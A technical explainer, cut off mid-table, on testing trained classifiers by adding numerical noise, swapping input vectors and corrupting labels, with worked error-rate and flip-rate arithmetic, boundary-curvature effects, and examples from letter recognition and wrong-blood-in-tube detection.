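# Testing trained classifiers with added noise and known errors: how to set the levels and read the results

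## What is altered, what stays fixed and what is measured

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. For example, it might label a scanned character as one of 26 letters, or a message as "spam" or "not spam". Developers train it on examples whose classes they know, then count its mistakes on other examples. The error rate they find applies to data of about the same quality as those test examples, but data in use are often worse. Nettleton, Orriols-Puig and Fornells (2010), in *A study of the effect of different types of noise*, identify two main sources of error in data. Sensors introduce measurement errors, and people or batch processes introduce random errors when they gather data, as when documents are digitised.

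One way to test a trained classifier is to damage the test examples by known amounts and count its mistakes again. A tester can add random amounts to the input numbers, replace some inputs with others, or make some of the recorded answers wrong, typically at a low, a medium and a high level. The tester then compares the error rate at each level with the rate on the undamaged examples to see how much the measured error changes as the data get worse.

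### The classifier, the test set and the error rate

A test set is a list of cases. Each case consists of an input vector, which is the list of numbers or categories that describes the case to the classifier, and an expected output, or label, which is the class that the test set records as the right answer. The classifier computes its decision from the input vector alone. The tester uses the expected output only afterwards, to compare it with that decision.

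The Neural Network Toolbox's *Appcr1* (2005), a MATLAB tutorial, gives a small example in which a network identifies letters. Each letter is a grid of 5 by 7 squares, each either 0 or 1, so the input vector has 35 elements. The expected output has 26 elements, with a 1 in the position of the right letter and 0 everywhere else. The network produces 26 numbers, and the position of the largest determines which letter it chooses.

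The decision error rate, e, is the fraction of cases on which the decision differs from the expected output. The test cases must be separate from those used to develop the classifier, or e will not indicate how the classifier performs on new data. MathWorks' *Character Recognition*, the current version of the same tutorial, describes the usual division: a training set to adjust the network, a validation set to stop training before the network overfits, and a test set as an independent measure of performance on new samples.

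The arithmetic from here on uses an example with two classes of equal size and 1,000 test cases, of which the classifier gets 50 wrong, so e = 5%. Some of those 50 errors may be unavoidable. If the classes overlap, so that identical input vectors sometimes belong to different classes, no classifier can get every case right. Statisticians call the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on given data the Bayes error, or best achievable error.

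The unaltered test set is called the clean set, but it may still contain many accidental errors, because "clean" means only that nobody has damaged it deliberately. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites empirical studies reporting that roughly 5% of labels in real-world data sets are incorrect, and even the widely used image collections MNIST and ImageNet contain some incorrect labels. At that rate, a set of 1,000 cases would have about 50 wrong labels, which equals the number of errors the classifier makes in the running example. The example therefore assumes, unless stated otherwise, that all 1,000 labels are right.

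### The three alterations

The tester copies the clean set and alters some or all of the cases in the copy. The altered share, r, is the fraction of cases altered. At r = 10%, 100 of the 1,000 cases in the running example are altered. Numerical noise also has a strength, σ, which is the standard deviation of the random amounts added. A level (low, medium or high) is a stated value of σ, r or both.

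| Alteration | What changes | Can the decision change? | Is the expected output still right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical noise | The numbers in the input vector | Yes | Usually, while the noise is small |
| Replaced input vector | The whole input vector | Yes | Only if the new vector belongs to the same class |
| Wrong expected output | The label | No | No |

A test case might consist of a grid showing the letter J and the label J. Numerical noise might change a 1 in the grid to 0.93 and a neighbouring 0 to 0.12. The picture is still a J, so the label is still right and a classifier that now answers "T" has made a mistake. With enough noise, though, nobody could tell which letter the grid originally showed, and the label would record only what the letter was before the noise was added.

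Suppose the tester replaces the grid for J with the grid for T but leaves the label as J. A classifier that reads the new grid perfectly answers "T", which adds one to the error count. If the tester instead keeps the grid for J and changes the label to T, the classifier correctly answers "J", and the error count again goes up by one. In both cases, the test counts a correct reading as an error because the grid and label no longer match. Replacing the grid can change the classifier's answer, but changing the label cannot, because the classifier never receives the label.

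Replaced vectors and wrong expected outputs are both "known" errors because the tester records which case was altered, the original vector or output, and its replacement. With this record, the tester can undo the alteration and count the classifier's errors on altered and unaltered cases separately.

The change in the error rate can understate how many decisions have changed. If numerical noise turns 30 right decisions in the running example into wrong ones and 10 wrong decisions into right ones, the number of errors rises from 50 to 70 and the error rate from 5% to 7%, but 40 decisions have changed. The flip rate is the fraction of cases on which the classifier's decision differs between the clean set and the altered set, whatever the label. Here it is 4%. If the noise had instead turned 20 right decisions into wrong ones and 20 wrong decisions into right ones, the flip rate would still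 be 4%, but the error rate would have stayed at 5%.

In symbols, let a be the number of cases that go from right to wrong, b the number that go from wrong to right, and c the number that go from one wrong class to another, all out of n. While the labels stay as they were,

change in error rate = (a − b) / n

flip rate = (a + b + c) / n

With two classes, c is zero because there is only one wrong answer. The flip rate is always at least as large as the change in the error rate, whether the error rate rises or falls. This no longer holds when the tester alters the labels. The flip rate is then zero at every level, and the error rate changes only because the expected outputs are wrong.

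Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Families using Instance-level IRT-Difficulty*, use a measure similar to the flip rate. They add noise to a growing share of the test cases, from none to all, and compare each model's decisions on the noisy set with its decisions on the original. They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A model that is wrong most of the time can still score well if its decisions stay the same when noise is added.

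### What stays fixed

The classifier must stay the same throughout the test, including its weights (the numbers set by training), its decision threshold and any preparation of the inputs, which is easy to overlook. Some software rescales every input by the average and spread of its batch, so adding noise to 100 cases in a batch of 1,000 shifts the scaled values of the other 900. Using scaling constants from training avoids this. A classifier that uses random numbers when it decides also needs to be run twice on the clean set. If the two runs disagree, part of any later flip rate will come from this randomness rather than from the alteration.

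Most research on noisy data studies noise in the training examples rather than in the test data. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys label noise, where models are trained on data whose labels are partly incorrect. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) uses a typical design. In each of ten runs, the researchers split the data at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing, then corrupted labels in the training part only, at levels from 0 to 40%, between pairs of classes that are easy to confuse. They trained a new classifier on each corrupted training set and evaluated it against the unaltered test labels.

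Results from that design do not carry over to a test of a fixed classifier. Wrong training labels can make the classifier worse, whereas wrong test labels lower its score without changing the classifier. "20% label noise" therefore means different things in the two kinds of experiment. Altering the inputs can change decisions in both designs, but the effects differ in size. Nettleton and colleagues compared four learning methods on thirteen classification problems and found that noise in the training data generally gave the methods the most difficulty.

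Fault injection can also target the model itself. To test the effects of failing memory or hardware, engineers corrupt a network's stored weights, or the circuits that compute with them, and feed it ordinary inputs. One corrupted weight can affect the decision on every case in the test set, whereas an altered input vector affects only its own case, as long as the preparation of the inputs is fixed as just described.

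### Noisy letters and planted bugs

Noise tests of this kind go back at least to the early 1990s. *APPCR1 Character recognition* (Beale, 1993), the script behind the MATLAB letter tutorial, compares two neural networks. The first was trained only on the 26 perfect letters. The second started as a copy of the first and was trained for ten more rounds, each on two perfect alphabets and two noisy ones (standard deviations 0.1 and 0.2), followed by a final round on perfect letters.

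Both networks then stay fixed while the script tests them at eleven noise levels, from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05. At each level it makes 100 noisy alphabets, which gives 2,600 decisions per network, and averages the errors. According to the Neural Network Toolbox's *System Performance*, neither network made errors at levels 0 and 0.05, but both were making errors by 0.2. The network trained with noise made far fewer errors on noisy letters than the other. The tutorial page mistakenly describes noise "of mean" 0.05 and 0.2. In the script, those figures are standard deviations and the mean is always 0.

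The experiment measures how much random noise it takes to change a network's decision about a familiar letter. Both networks trained on the same perfect letters used in the test, so an error rate of zero at level 0 does not show that they would recognize a J in another typeface. The design suits its purpose well because the noise levels are explicit, every noisy letter has a known right answer, and both networks are tested on the same noisy letters, which makes the comparison fair. The MathWorks version keeps this design, with noise levels up to 1 and 30 noisy copies of each letter, but limits values to the range 0 to 1, so a given σ does not produce quite the same noise in the two versions.

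The idea of planting errors on purpose has an older source in software engineering. In 1970 the programmer Gerald Weinberg described a scheme in which a system would put random errors into a program, keep a hidden record of them, and see how many the programmer found. He took the idea from SAGE, an air-defence system whose operators watched radar screens for very rare events. Artificial events kept the operators alert, and because the system controlled those events, it could also score each operator. Weinberg wanted to train and motivate programmers. Harlan Mills of IBM turned the scheme into a statistical method. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) describes this method as "randomly inserting known errors" and then testing for both inserted and original errors to estimate how many errors the program contains.

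Planting errors in a classifier's test set is only partly analogous to planting bugs in software. Bugs are planted in a program to test whether a person or procedure finds them. When errors are planted in a test set, the classifier is not expected to find them, and it cannot if they are in the labels. Wrong expected outputs are closest to the software practice, because they also test the checking procedure rather than the product.

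### Names in the literature

Researchers mostly call noise in the inputs attribute noise and noise in the recorded answers class noise or label noise, while "known-error injection" is not a settled term for tests of classifiers. Yang, Wu and Zhu (2004) use this division between attribute and class noise, as does the title of *Class Noise vs. Attribute Noise* (2004). Nettleton and colleagues also distinguish noise in the training data from noise in the test data. In these terms, numerical noise is attribute noise in the test data, and a wrong expected output is label noise in the test data. Replaced input vectors are an extreme form of attribute noise and fit the scheme less well, because every attribute changes at once and the new values may describe a valid case of another class.

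The same noise percentage can mean different things. KEEL, a public collection of data sets for machine learning, offers versions with 5, 10, 15 and 20% attribute noise. KEEL's *Attribute Noise data sets* explains that the figure applies to each attribute separately. At 20%, about a fifth of the cases receive a random value in the first attribute, about a fifth receive one in the second, and so on. If the cases are chosen independently for each of the 13 attributes in the collection's wine data, only 0.8 to the power 13, or about 5%, of the cases remain unchanged, so "20% noise" corresponds to an altered share r of about 95%.

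No standard recipe in this literature seems to combine all three alterations on one test set, though an industrial standard or a validation handbook may well contain one. KEEL's attribute-noise collection covers part of this, with a version that has clean training data and noisy test data, which suits a fixed classifier. KEEL has no equivalent for wrong labels, since its *Class Noise data sets* add noise only to the training partitions and leave the test sets unchanged. Fabra-Boluda and colleagues likewise add noise to the inputs of their test cases but not to the labels. Researchers who want to know how good a classifier is have good reason to keep the test labels correct.

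## Numerical noise added to the inputs

Each position in an input vector is a feature, such as a temperature, a pressure or the brightness of one pixel. A test with numerical noise has six steps:

1. Scale each feature so that its standard deviation is 1, using constants from the training data.
2. For every case and every feature, draw a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Add it to the scaled value.
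4. Convert the values back to their original units. If a value is impossible, such as a negative pressure, either move it to the nearest possible value (clipping) or draw again (rejection).
5. Run the fixed classifier on the noisy vectors and count the errors and the flips.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new draws and average the results.

Scaling keeps the noise comparable between features. An error of 5 degrees is large for a temperature, but an error of 5 pascals is negligible for an air pressure of 100,000 pascals. Agarwal (2021), in *Machine learning models for prediction of droplet collision outcomes*, added scaled noise to the inputs of classifiers that predict whether two colliding droplets bounce, merge or separate. The aim was to test how well the classifiers tolerate measurement errors, which published droplet experiments report to be as high as 10%.

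### Rules for numbers and categories

Fabra-Boluda and colleagues get the same effect without rescaling the data. If a feature has standard deviation s and the noise level is ν, they draw the new value x′ from a normal distribution with mean x and standard deviation νs. They use ν = 0.2, so if heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 cm, and a recorded height of 170 cm usually ends up between 166 and 174 cm. On scaled features, s is 1, so ν equals σ.

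A category such as a colour has no standard deviation, so they sometimes replace it with a random one. They first turn the level into a probability, α = 1 − exp(−ν), which is 0 when ν is 0 and approaches 1 as ν grows. With probability 1 − α the original value stays. With probability α they draw a value according to how often each one occurs in the data, and this draw may return the original. In symbols,

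p′ = αp + (1 − α)t

where p lists the observed frequencies, t has a 1 for the original value and 0 elsewhere, and p′ gives the chances for the new value.

Suppose 60% of the cases are red, 30% blue and 10% green. At ν = 0.2, α is about 0.18. A red value changes with probability 0.18 × 0.4, or 7%, and a green one with probability 0.18 × 0.9, or 16%, so the rule changes the rare green values more than twice as often as the common red ones. It keeps the overall frequencies the same on average, but numerical noise multiplies a feature's spread by √(1 + ν²), an increase of 2% at ν = 0.2 and 41% at ν = 1. The same ν may not disturb a number and a category equally.

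### Why a decision flips

Take a classifier with two classes that computes a score from d features with fixed weights:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

A linear classifier chooses one class when its score f(x) is positive and the other when it is negative. The points with score 0 form a flat boundary. The distance from a case x to this boundary is m = |f(x)| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

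Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of a case with a positive score. The score changes by a weighted sum of normal amounts, which is itself normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The decision flips if the change is below −f(x), which means more than m/σ standard deviations below zero. So

flip probability = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With m = 1, the flip probability is about 0.003% at σ = 0.25, 2.3% at σ = 0.5 and 16% at σ = 1. It never exceeds 50%, however strong the noise.

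The formula does not include the number of features, because only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. More features do make the whole noise vector longer. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear classifier that gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1. Solving the formula for m gives a distance of 0.23 to the boundary. For a picture made of 3,072 numbers, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far.

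Ford and colleagues found that many neural networks behave almost as if their boundaries were flat, although they are not. For each test image, they measured the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest input that it got wrong. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, most results lay close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The search can miss the nearest error, so the measured distances may be too large.

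With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary. If these boundaries are flat, the flip probability is at least Φ(−m/σ) for the nearest rival and at most the sum of Φ(−m/σ) over all rivals.

Cases near the boundary flip first because the flip probability falls steeply with distance. At σ = 0.5 it is 31% for a case at distance 0.25, 2.3% at distance 1 and 0.003% at distance 2. Fabra-Boluda and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used the answers of many models to estimate how difficult each test case was. Most of their 18 kinds of classifier changed their decisions more often on difficult cases, probably because those cases lie near a boundary or where classes overlap. In one exception, the easiest group of handwritten digits included 479 sixes, but after they added noise to the whole group, a rule-based classifier called JRip assigned only 256 cases in it to "6".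 A case that is easy for most models can apparently still lie close to one model's boundary.

Small flip probabilities take many draws to measure. According to *Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations* (2016), estimating a probability of about 10⁻ᵏ with a relative standard error below 10% takes more than 10ᵏ⁺² draws. For a single case with a flip probability of 1 in 10,000, that means over a million classifier runs. Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reduce the computation with multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. An error rate averaged over a whole test set usually needs far fewer draws per case.

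### Why noise can correct a decision

With two classes, the same formula gives the probability that noise corrects a wrong decision at distance m, Φ(−m/σ). Suppose the 950 right decisions in the running example all lie at distance 2 and the 50 wrong ones at distance 0.5. At σ = 0.5, noise reverses almost none of the right decisions and about 8 of the wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 5% to 4.2%. At σ = 1, it reverses about 22 right decisions and about 15 wrong ones, so the error rate rises to 5.6%.

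Real cases lie at many distances from the boundary, and when σ is small, noise is likely to change only the decisions close to it. If there are R right and W wrong decisions per unit of distance near the boundary, adding up Φ(−m/σ) over all distances gives about 0.4σR spoiled decisions and 0.4σW corrected ones. With R = 100, W = 60 and σ = 0.25, noise spoils about 10 decisions and corrects about 6.

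If a classifier has the lowest achievable error, R and W are equal because the two classes are equally common at its decision boundary. Small amounts of noise then barely change the error rate, even if many decisions flip. A steady error rate at small σ is therefore weak evidence that the decisions are stable.

Published measures differ in how they count these corrections. Ford and colleagues assign σ = 0 to every image that the network gets wrong, which excludes corrections. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define "probabilistic robustness" as the probability that the decision on a noisy input is right, but also describe it as the probability that the decision stays unchanged. These definitions are equivalent only if the original decision was right. For a wrong decision at distance 1 from the decision boundary, with two classes and σ = 1, the noisy decision has a 16% probability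 of being right and an 84% probability of being unchanged.

### What a curved boundary changes

When the boundary bends away from the case, like the near side of a ball, the flat-boundary formula gives too high a flip probability, because noise that moves the case sideways also takes it further from the boundary. When the boundary bends around the case, the formula gives too low a probability. Structural engineers use the same formula to estimate the chance that a structure fails. *Marginal and total exceedance probabilities of environmental contours* (2020) notes that the flat approximation overestimates this chance if the failure region is convex, but not if it is concave.

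In an extreme case, the boundary is a sphere of radius m centred on the test case. A noisy copy then crosses the boundary whenever the noise vector is longer than m, whatever its direction. This happens with the probability that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom per feature exceeds (m/σ)². With m = 1 and σ = 0.5, the probability is 13.5% for 2 features and 95% for 10, compared with 2.3% for a flat boundary.

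For milder curves, engineers use Breitung's 1984 correction, described in *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021). It multiplies Φ(−m/σ) by (1 + mκ)^(−1/2) for each direction along the boundary, where κ is the curvature in that direction. The curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the boundary best, and it is positive when the boundary bends away from the case. With two features, if the region of the other class is a disc of radius 1 whose edge is at distance 1 from the case, the correction lowers 2.3% to 1.6%, close to the exact 1.5%. With ten features and a ball of radius 1, there are nine curved directions, and the correction gives 0.1% when the exact figure is about 0.016%. The correction is exact only in the limit of large m/σ, so it can be far off at the noise levels that flip many decisions.

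The effects of slight curvature can also add up over many features. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a curved boundary responds to random noise much as a flat one does if mκ, the distance to the boundary times its curvature, is at most 0.2 divided by the number of features. For 3,072 features, the condition requires a radius of curvature more than 15,000 times m. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and their estimates were accurate for several deep networks.

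Other evidence gives less support to the assumption that the boundary is flat. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes a test in which researchers added Gaussian noise to all 784 pixels of one correctly classified digit. The network had only two layers of 20 neurons, but covering the region of wrong answers would still have taken a huge number of flat boundaries.

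### Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise

Two kinds of noise with the same σ can have very different effects. Gaussian noise consists mostly of small amounts, with a few large ones. Uniform noise makes every amount between −1.73σ and +1.73σ equally likely. Impulse noise leaves most values unchanged and changes a few drastically, as when a sensor fails or a pixel turns white.

The table gives the flip probability for a single-feature classifier and a case at distance 1 from the boundary. The impulse noise adds +5 or −5, with equal probability, to 0.25%, 1% or 4% of the values, which gives the stated σ.

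| σ | Gaussian | Uniform | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0% | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 16% | 21% | 2% |

Impulse noise flips the most decisions at σ = 0.25 and the fewest at σ = 1, so σ alone is not enough to describe the test.

The choice of noise distribution matters less when the decision depends about equally on many features, because the sum of many small independent amounts is close to normal whatever their distribution. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) tested types of noise ranging from noise in a few pixels to noise in all of them. A formula with one fitted constant predicted how much noise a linear digit classifier could tolerate, and the same constant worked for VGG-19, a deep image network, on 200 photographs.

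Ideally, the noise should resemble the errors the classifier will meet in use. Gaussian noise suits errors with many small causes, such as electronic noise in a sensor. Uniform noise suits rounding, since a value rounded to the nearest whole number is off by anything up to 0.5 in either direction. Franceschi and colleagues modelled the rounding of pixel values as uniform noise and correctly predicted that VGG-19 would still give most photographs the same class after heavy rounding, for example to 3 bits. Impulse noise suits typing errors and transmission faults.

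Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the usual Gaussian and uniform noise distributions "merely illustrative" in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*. A tester is supposed to justify the distribution with evidence from the application, but they think this is often infeasible. A poor choice can understate the risk. Their method searches a set of possible distributions for the one that causes the most errors. This is more cautious, but the result still depends on which distributions are in the set and on the limit on the size of the noise.

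Wang and colleagues also point out that real noise often depends on the input. For example, camera noise can be stronger in dark parts of a picture, and motion blur increases with the speed of the object. Adding noise with the same σ everywhere doesn't reproduce this dependence. Franceschi and colleagues tested a simple form of input-dependent noise on 30,000 photographs by adding noise only to nearly white pixels. Their predictions held approximately, though photographs with a lot of white sometimes tolerated more noise than predicted, perhaps because white pixels often belong to the background.

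### Noise shared between features

Independent noise partly cancels out over many features, but a shared error, such as a temperature drift that affects every pixel of a camera alike, does not. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ (the table of variances and covariances between features), the score changes with standard deviation √(wᵀΣw), so

flip probability = Φ(−|f(x)| / √(wᵀΣw))

If a classifier weights 100 features equally and a case lies at distance m = 1 from the decision boundary, independent noise with σ = 0.1 almost never flips the decision, because m/σ is 10. If all 100 features have the same error, the score moves ten times as much and the flip probability is 16%. But a shared error never flips the decision of a classifier that uses only the difference between two features, because the error cancels out.

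A tester who has repeated measurements of the same object can estimate Σ from them and draw correlated noise. Without such measurements, it is worth running one test with independent noise and another in which related features share the same error.

### Three hard cases

Adding noise can push a feature outside its valid range. In Agarwal's data, the ratio of the two drop sizes runs from 0 to 1 and equals exactly 1 in most cases. Agarwal's formula adds noise without limit, so about half of the noisy copies of these cases have an impossible ratio above 1. Clipping resets those ratios to 1, which leaves half the copies with no noise in this feature and lowers the average by 0.4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. Rejecting the impossible values keeps only the downward draws and lowers the average by 0.8σ. With either method, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of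 about 0.6σ.

Clipping and rejection can also give different flip rates. If the classifier uses only this ratio and its boundary is m below 1, the flip probability is Φ(−m/σ) with clipping and twice that with rejection. In the newer MATLAB letter test, where every pixel starts at 0 or 1, clipping removes about half the noise. Testers should report which method they used and how many values it affected.

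Agarwal also trained classifiers on three additional features computed from the measured ones. One of them, for drops of equal size, is B − √(3.12/We), where B measures how far off-centre the collision is and We, the Weber number, compares the drops' inertia with their surface tension. At B = 0.5 and We = 50, its value is 0.25. If noise raises B to 0.6, the computed feature should rise to 0.35, but independent noise on every feature would almost certainly give it some other value. The classifier then receives a combination of numbers that no measurement error could produce, and a flipped prediction on that input is weak evidence of how it handles noisy measurements. Adding noise only to the measured features and recomputing the others avoids this problem.

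If a linear classifier gives a feature zero weight, noise in that feature never changes the decision. Franceschi and colleagues give the example of a classifier that uses only the first of its d features, so noise in the other d − 1 makes the input look worse without affecting the score. Adding noise to one feature at a time shows which features the decisions depend on. Fabra-Boluda and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding noise only to the most relevant features.

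If a feature never varied in the training data, the test can make it look as if the classifier ignores that feature. The feature's standard deviation s is 0, so the rule νs adds no noise to it at any level ν. The classifier may still give it a large weight, as could happen with a corner pixel that was blank in every training letter. To check whether it does, the tester has to choose a noise strength for that feature directly, in the feature's own units.

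## Replaced input vectors

Unlike numerical noise, replacement leaves no trace of the original case in the input vector, and only the expected output still belongs to that case. The new vector can come from four sources, which imitate different faults. In the table, d is the running example's error rate on the replaced cases, which is worked out below.

| Source of the new vector | Fault it imitates | d | Detectable from the vector alone? |
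|---|---|---|---|
| Another case, chosen at random | Swapped records, a stuck sensor | 50% | No |
| A case of a different class | The most harmful swaps | 95% | No |
| Random numbers within the legal range | A disconnected sensor, a misread file format | 50% | Often |
| An input from outside the classifier's domain | A wrong file | 50% | Depends on how unusual it is |

A stuck sensor keeps sending an old reading, so the classifier receives a valid vector from an earlier case. A wrong file might be a photograph of a dog, scaled down to 5 by 7 squares and sent to the letter classifier. This is a foreign input, a type of input that the developers never intended the classifier to handle.

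In hospital laboratories, "wrong blood in tube" is a kind of swapped record in which the blood comes from someone other than the patient named on the label. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* (Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual estimate as 1 in 1,000 samples and cites another of 4.3 in 1,000 that includes undetected swaps. Laboratories catch some record errors before they analyse the blood. *An Overview of Complete Blood Count Sample Rejection Rates* describes a laboratory that rejected 2,280 of 231,008 samples, about 1%, because of wrong medical records.

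### The error rate on the altered set

Suppose the tester picks a share r of the n cases at random and replaces their vectors. The other (1 − r)n cases are unchanged, so on average the classifier still gets a fraction e of them wrong. It gets a fraction d of the rn replaced cases wrong. Adding the errors and dividing by n gives

error on the altered set = (1 − r)e + r·d

The error rate therefore rises by r(d − e), in a straight line from e at r = 0 to d at r = 1.

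In the running example, e is 5% and the two classes are equally common. A vector from a random case has a 50% chance of belonging to the same class as the label. The classifier's decision disagrees with the label 5% of the time if the vector belongs to that class and 95% of the time if it belongs to the other. So d = 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 95% = 50%. If the tester always takes the new vector from the other class, d is 95%.

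| Altered share r | Error, random case | Error, other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 5.45% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 30% | 18.5% | 32% |

The tester could have calculated these figures without running the classifier on a single replaced vector. Whenever the tester chooses the new vector without regard to the label,

d = 1 − (p₁q₁ + … + p_K q_K)

where p_k is the share of replaced cases with label k and q_k is the share of new vectors that the classifier assigns to class k. With K equally common classes, d is 1 − 1/K whatever the classifier does. That is 50% for two classes and 96% for the 26 letters. It also explains why random numbers and foreign inputs give 50% in the running example.

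The effect of replacing a given share of input vectors depends on the class proportions. If 90% of cases belong to one class and the classifier's decisions have the same proportions, random replacement gives d = 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 18%. At r = 10%, the error rate rises from 5% to 6.3%, compared with 9.5% for equal classes. Most replacements swap one case of the common class for another, which doesn't raise the error rate.

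The size of the rise can also make a good classifier look fragile. Suppose there are again two equal classes, and the tester replaces 30% of the vectors with vectors from the other class. The error rate of a worse classifier, with e = 20%, rises by 18 points to 38%, while the better classifier's rises by 27 points, from 5% to 32%. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input has an error rate of 50% at every level, so it would appear perfectly robust.

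### Correct readings counted as errors

At r = 10% with vectors from the other class, about 95 of the 100 replaced cases count as errors even though the classifier classifies their new vectors correctly. The remaining 5 or so count as correct because it misclassifies the new vectors.

With a record of the replacements, the tester can correct the score. If the tester swapped vectors between pairs of cases, scoring each vector against its own class gives the original 50 errors again, because the set still contains the same vectors and classes. Random numbers and most foreign inputs have no correct class, so any decision about them is arbitrary.

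The flip rate is no better as a measure here, because the decision should change when an input vector is replaced with one from the other class. In the running example it changes in about 90% of the replaced cases, and with a perfect classifier it would change in all of them. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) uses a similar measure, the probability that a realistic disturbance, such as a measurement or data-processing error, changes a decision. That measure works for small disturbances that should not affect the decision.

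Replaced vectors can still cause real errors when the classifier is in use. If a laboratory swaps two patients' blood samples, a correct reading of the wrong sample may lead to the wrong treatment. The mixture formula estimates how much such faults add to a system's overall error rate. In the running example, swaps in 4.3 of every 1,000 cases would raise the error rate from 5% to about 5.2%. Only a check outside the classifier can prevent these errors, because the vector the classifier receives is ordinary.

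### Measuring rejection instead

It is more informative to test whether the system detects that something is wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out that models normally make a prediction even when it is likely to be inaccurate. A system with a reject option can withhold its decision or flag the case for a person to check. The draft ISO/IEC robustness standard (2025) likewise suggests assessing whether a system detects foreign inputs if it relies on handing control to an operator.

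*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a common rule that accepts the classifier's decision if its highest class probability reaches a threshold and otherwise rejects the input. A higher threshold usually lowers the error rate among accepted inputs but rejects more inputs. The paper distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs in regions where the classes overlap, such as a letter halfway between O and Q, from novelty rejection, for inputs in regions with little or no training data.

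A confidence threshold is better at rejecting ambiguous inputs than unfamiliar ones. A linear classifier's score grows with distance from the boundary, so a foreign input far from all the training data can receive a very confident decision. Testers should therefore record confidence on the replaced inputs as well as the number of rejections. High confidence is a bad sign if the replacement is random numbers or a foreign input, but a good classifier should give high confidence for a valid vector from another case.

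A detector assigns each input a score for how unusual it is. Researchers often summarise its performance with two figures:

- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.
- FPR95, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) defines it, is the share of normal inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of foreign ones.

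*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, recommends against relying on AUROC alone, because a detector in use has a single threshold and every false alarm has consequences. The same detector had the best AUROC and the lowest FPR95 for eight of the benchmark's nine kinds of anomaly, but not for the ninth.

### Finding swapped blood samples

To recognize a swapped record, a detector must compare the new vector with something else. Sürmeli and colleagues compared each patient's blood count with the same patient's previous one, taken at most 30 days earlier. Their data came from a German hospital and included almost 800,000 samples. To imitate swaps, they exchanged the later samples of patients from the same ward on the same day, until about half of the pairs were mismatched. They then trained a classifier on the differences in nine blood values between the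 two samples in each pair.

The AUROC was 97.9%, yet most alarms would be false in practice. With the threshold set to catch 80% of swaps, and assuming swaps in 0.5% of samples, only about 17% of alarms would be correct. The reason is clear from

share of alarms that are correct = r·h / (r·h + (1 − r)·f)

where h is the share of replaced inputs that the detector flags and f is the share of normal inputs that it flags. The published figures imply that f is about 1.9%. In 10,000 pairs with 50 swaps, the detector would find 40 swaps and raise about 190 false alarms.

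If half of the pairs were swapped, as in the researchers' own data, about 98% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A replacement test with r = 10% or 30% therefore makes alarms look far more trustworthy than they will be when the fault is rare. Testers should report h and f separately and calculate the share of correct alarms from a realistic fault rate.

*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes a test of a similar detector on mostly young patients. When swaps were assumed to be rare, 1% to 67% of alarms were correct, depending on the threshold.

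People also find this kind of error hard to spot. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* describes an experiment in which researchers altered some results of two blood-sugar tests to imitate swapped samples. A program detected the altered results with an AUROC of 79%, while laboratory experts reached at most 73%.

### Detecting inputs from an unknown class

In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested 17 detectors on table rows from a class the classifier had been given no examples of. Such rows are harder to detect as foreign input than a photograph of a dog. The main classifier, TabPFN v2, takes a set of labelled examples along with each query and predicts from them without changing its parameters. For each of 14 tables, the researchers left one small class out of the examples, then measured how well each detector separated rows of that class from rows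 of the known classes.

All the test rows came from sources absent from the examples, such as other people or time periods. This matters because a system in use will constantly receive ordinary cases from new customers or patients, and it should accept them. The last column below shows the result when the known-class rows came from sources in the examples instead.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | AUROC, familiar sources |
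|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own confidence | 56.6% | 68.1% | 67.6% |
| Distance to the nearest examples | 74.2% | 59.1% | 78.6% |
| CCD, the researchers' method | 81.8% | 50.3% | 86.5% |

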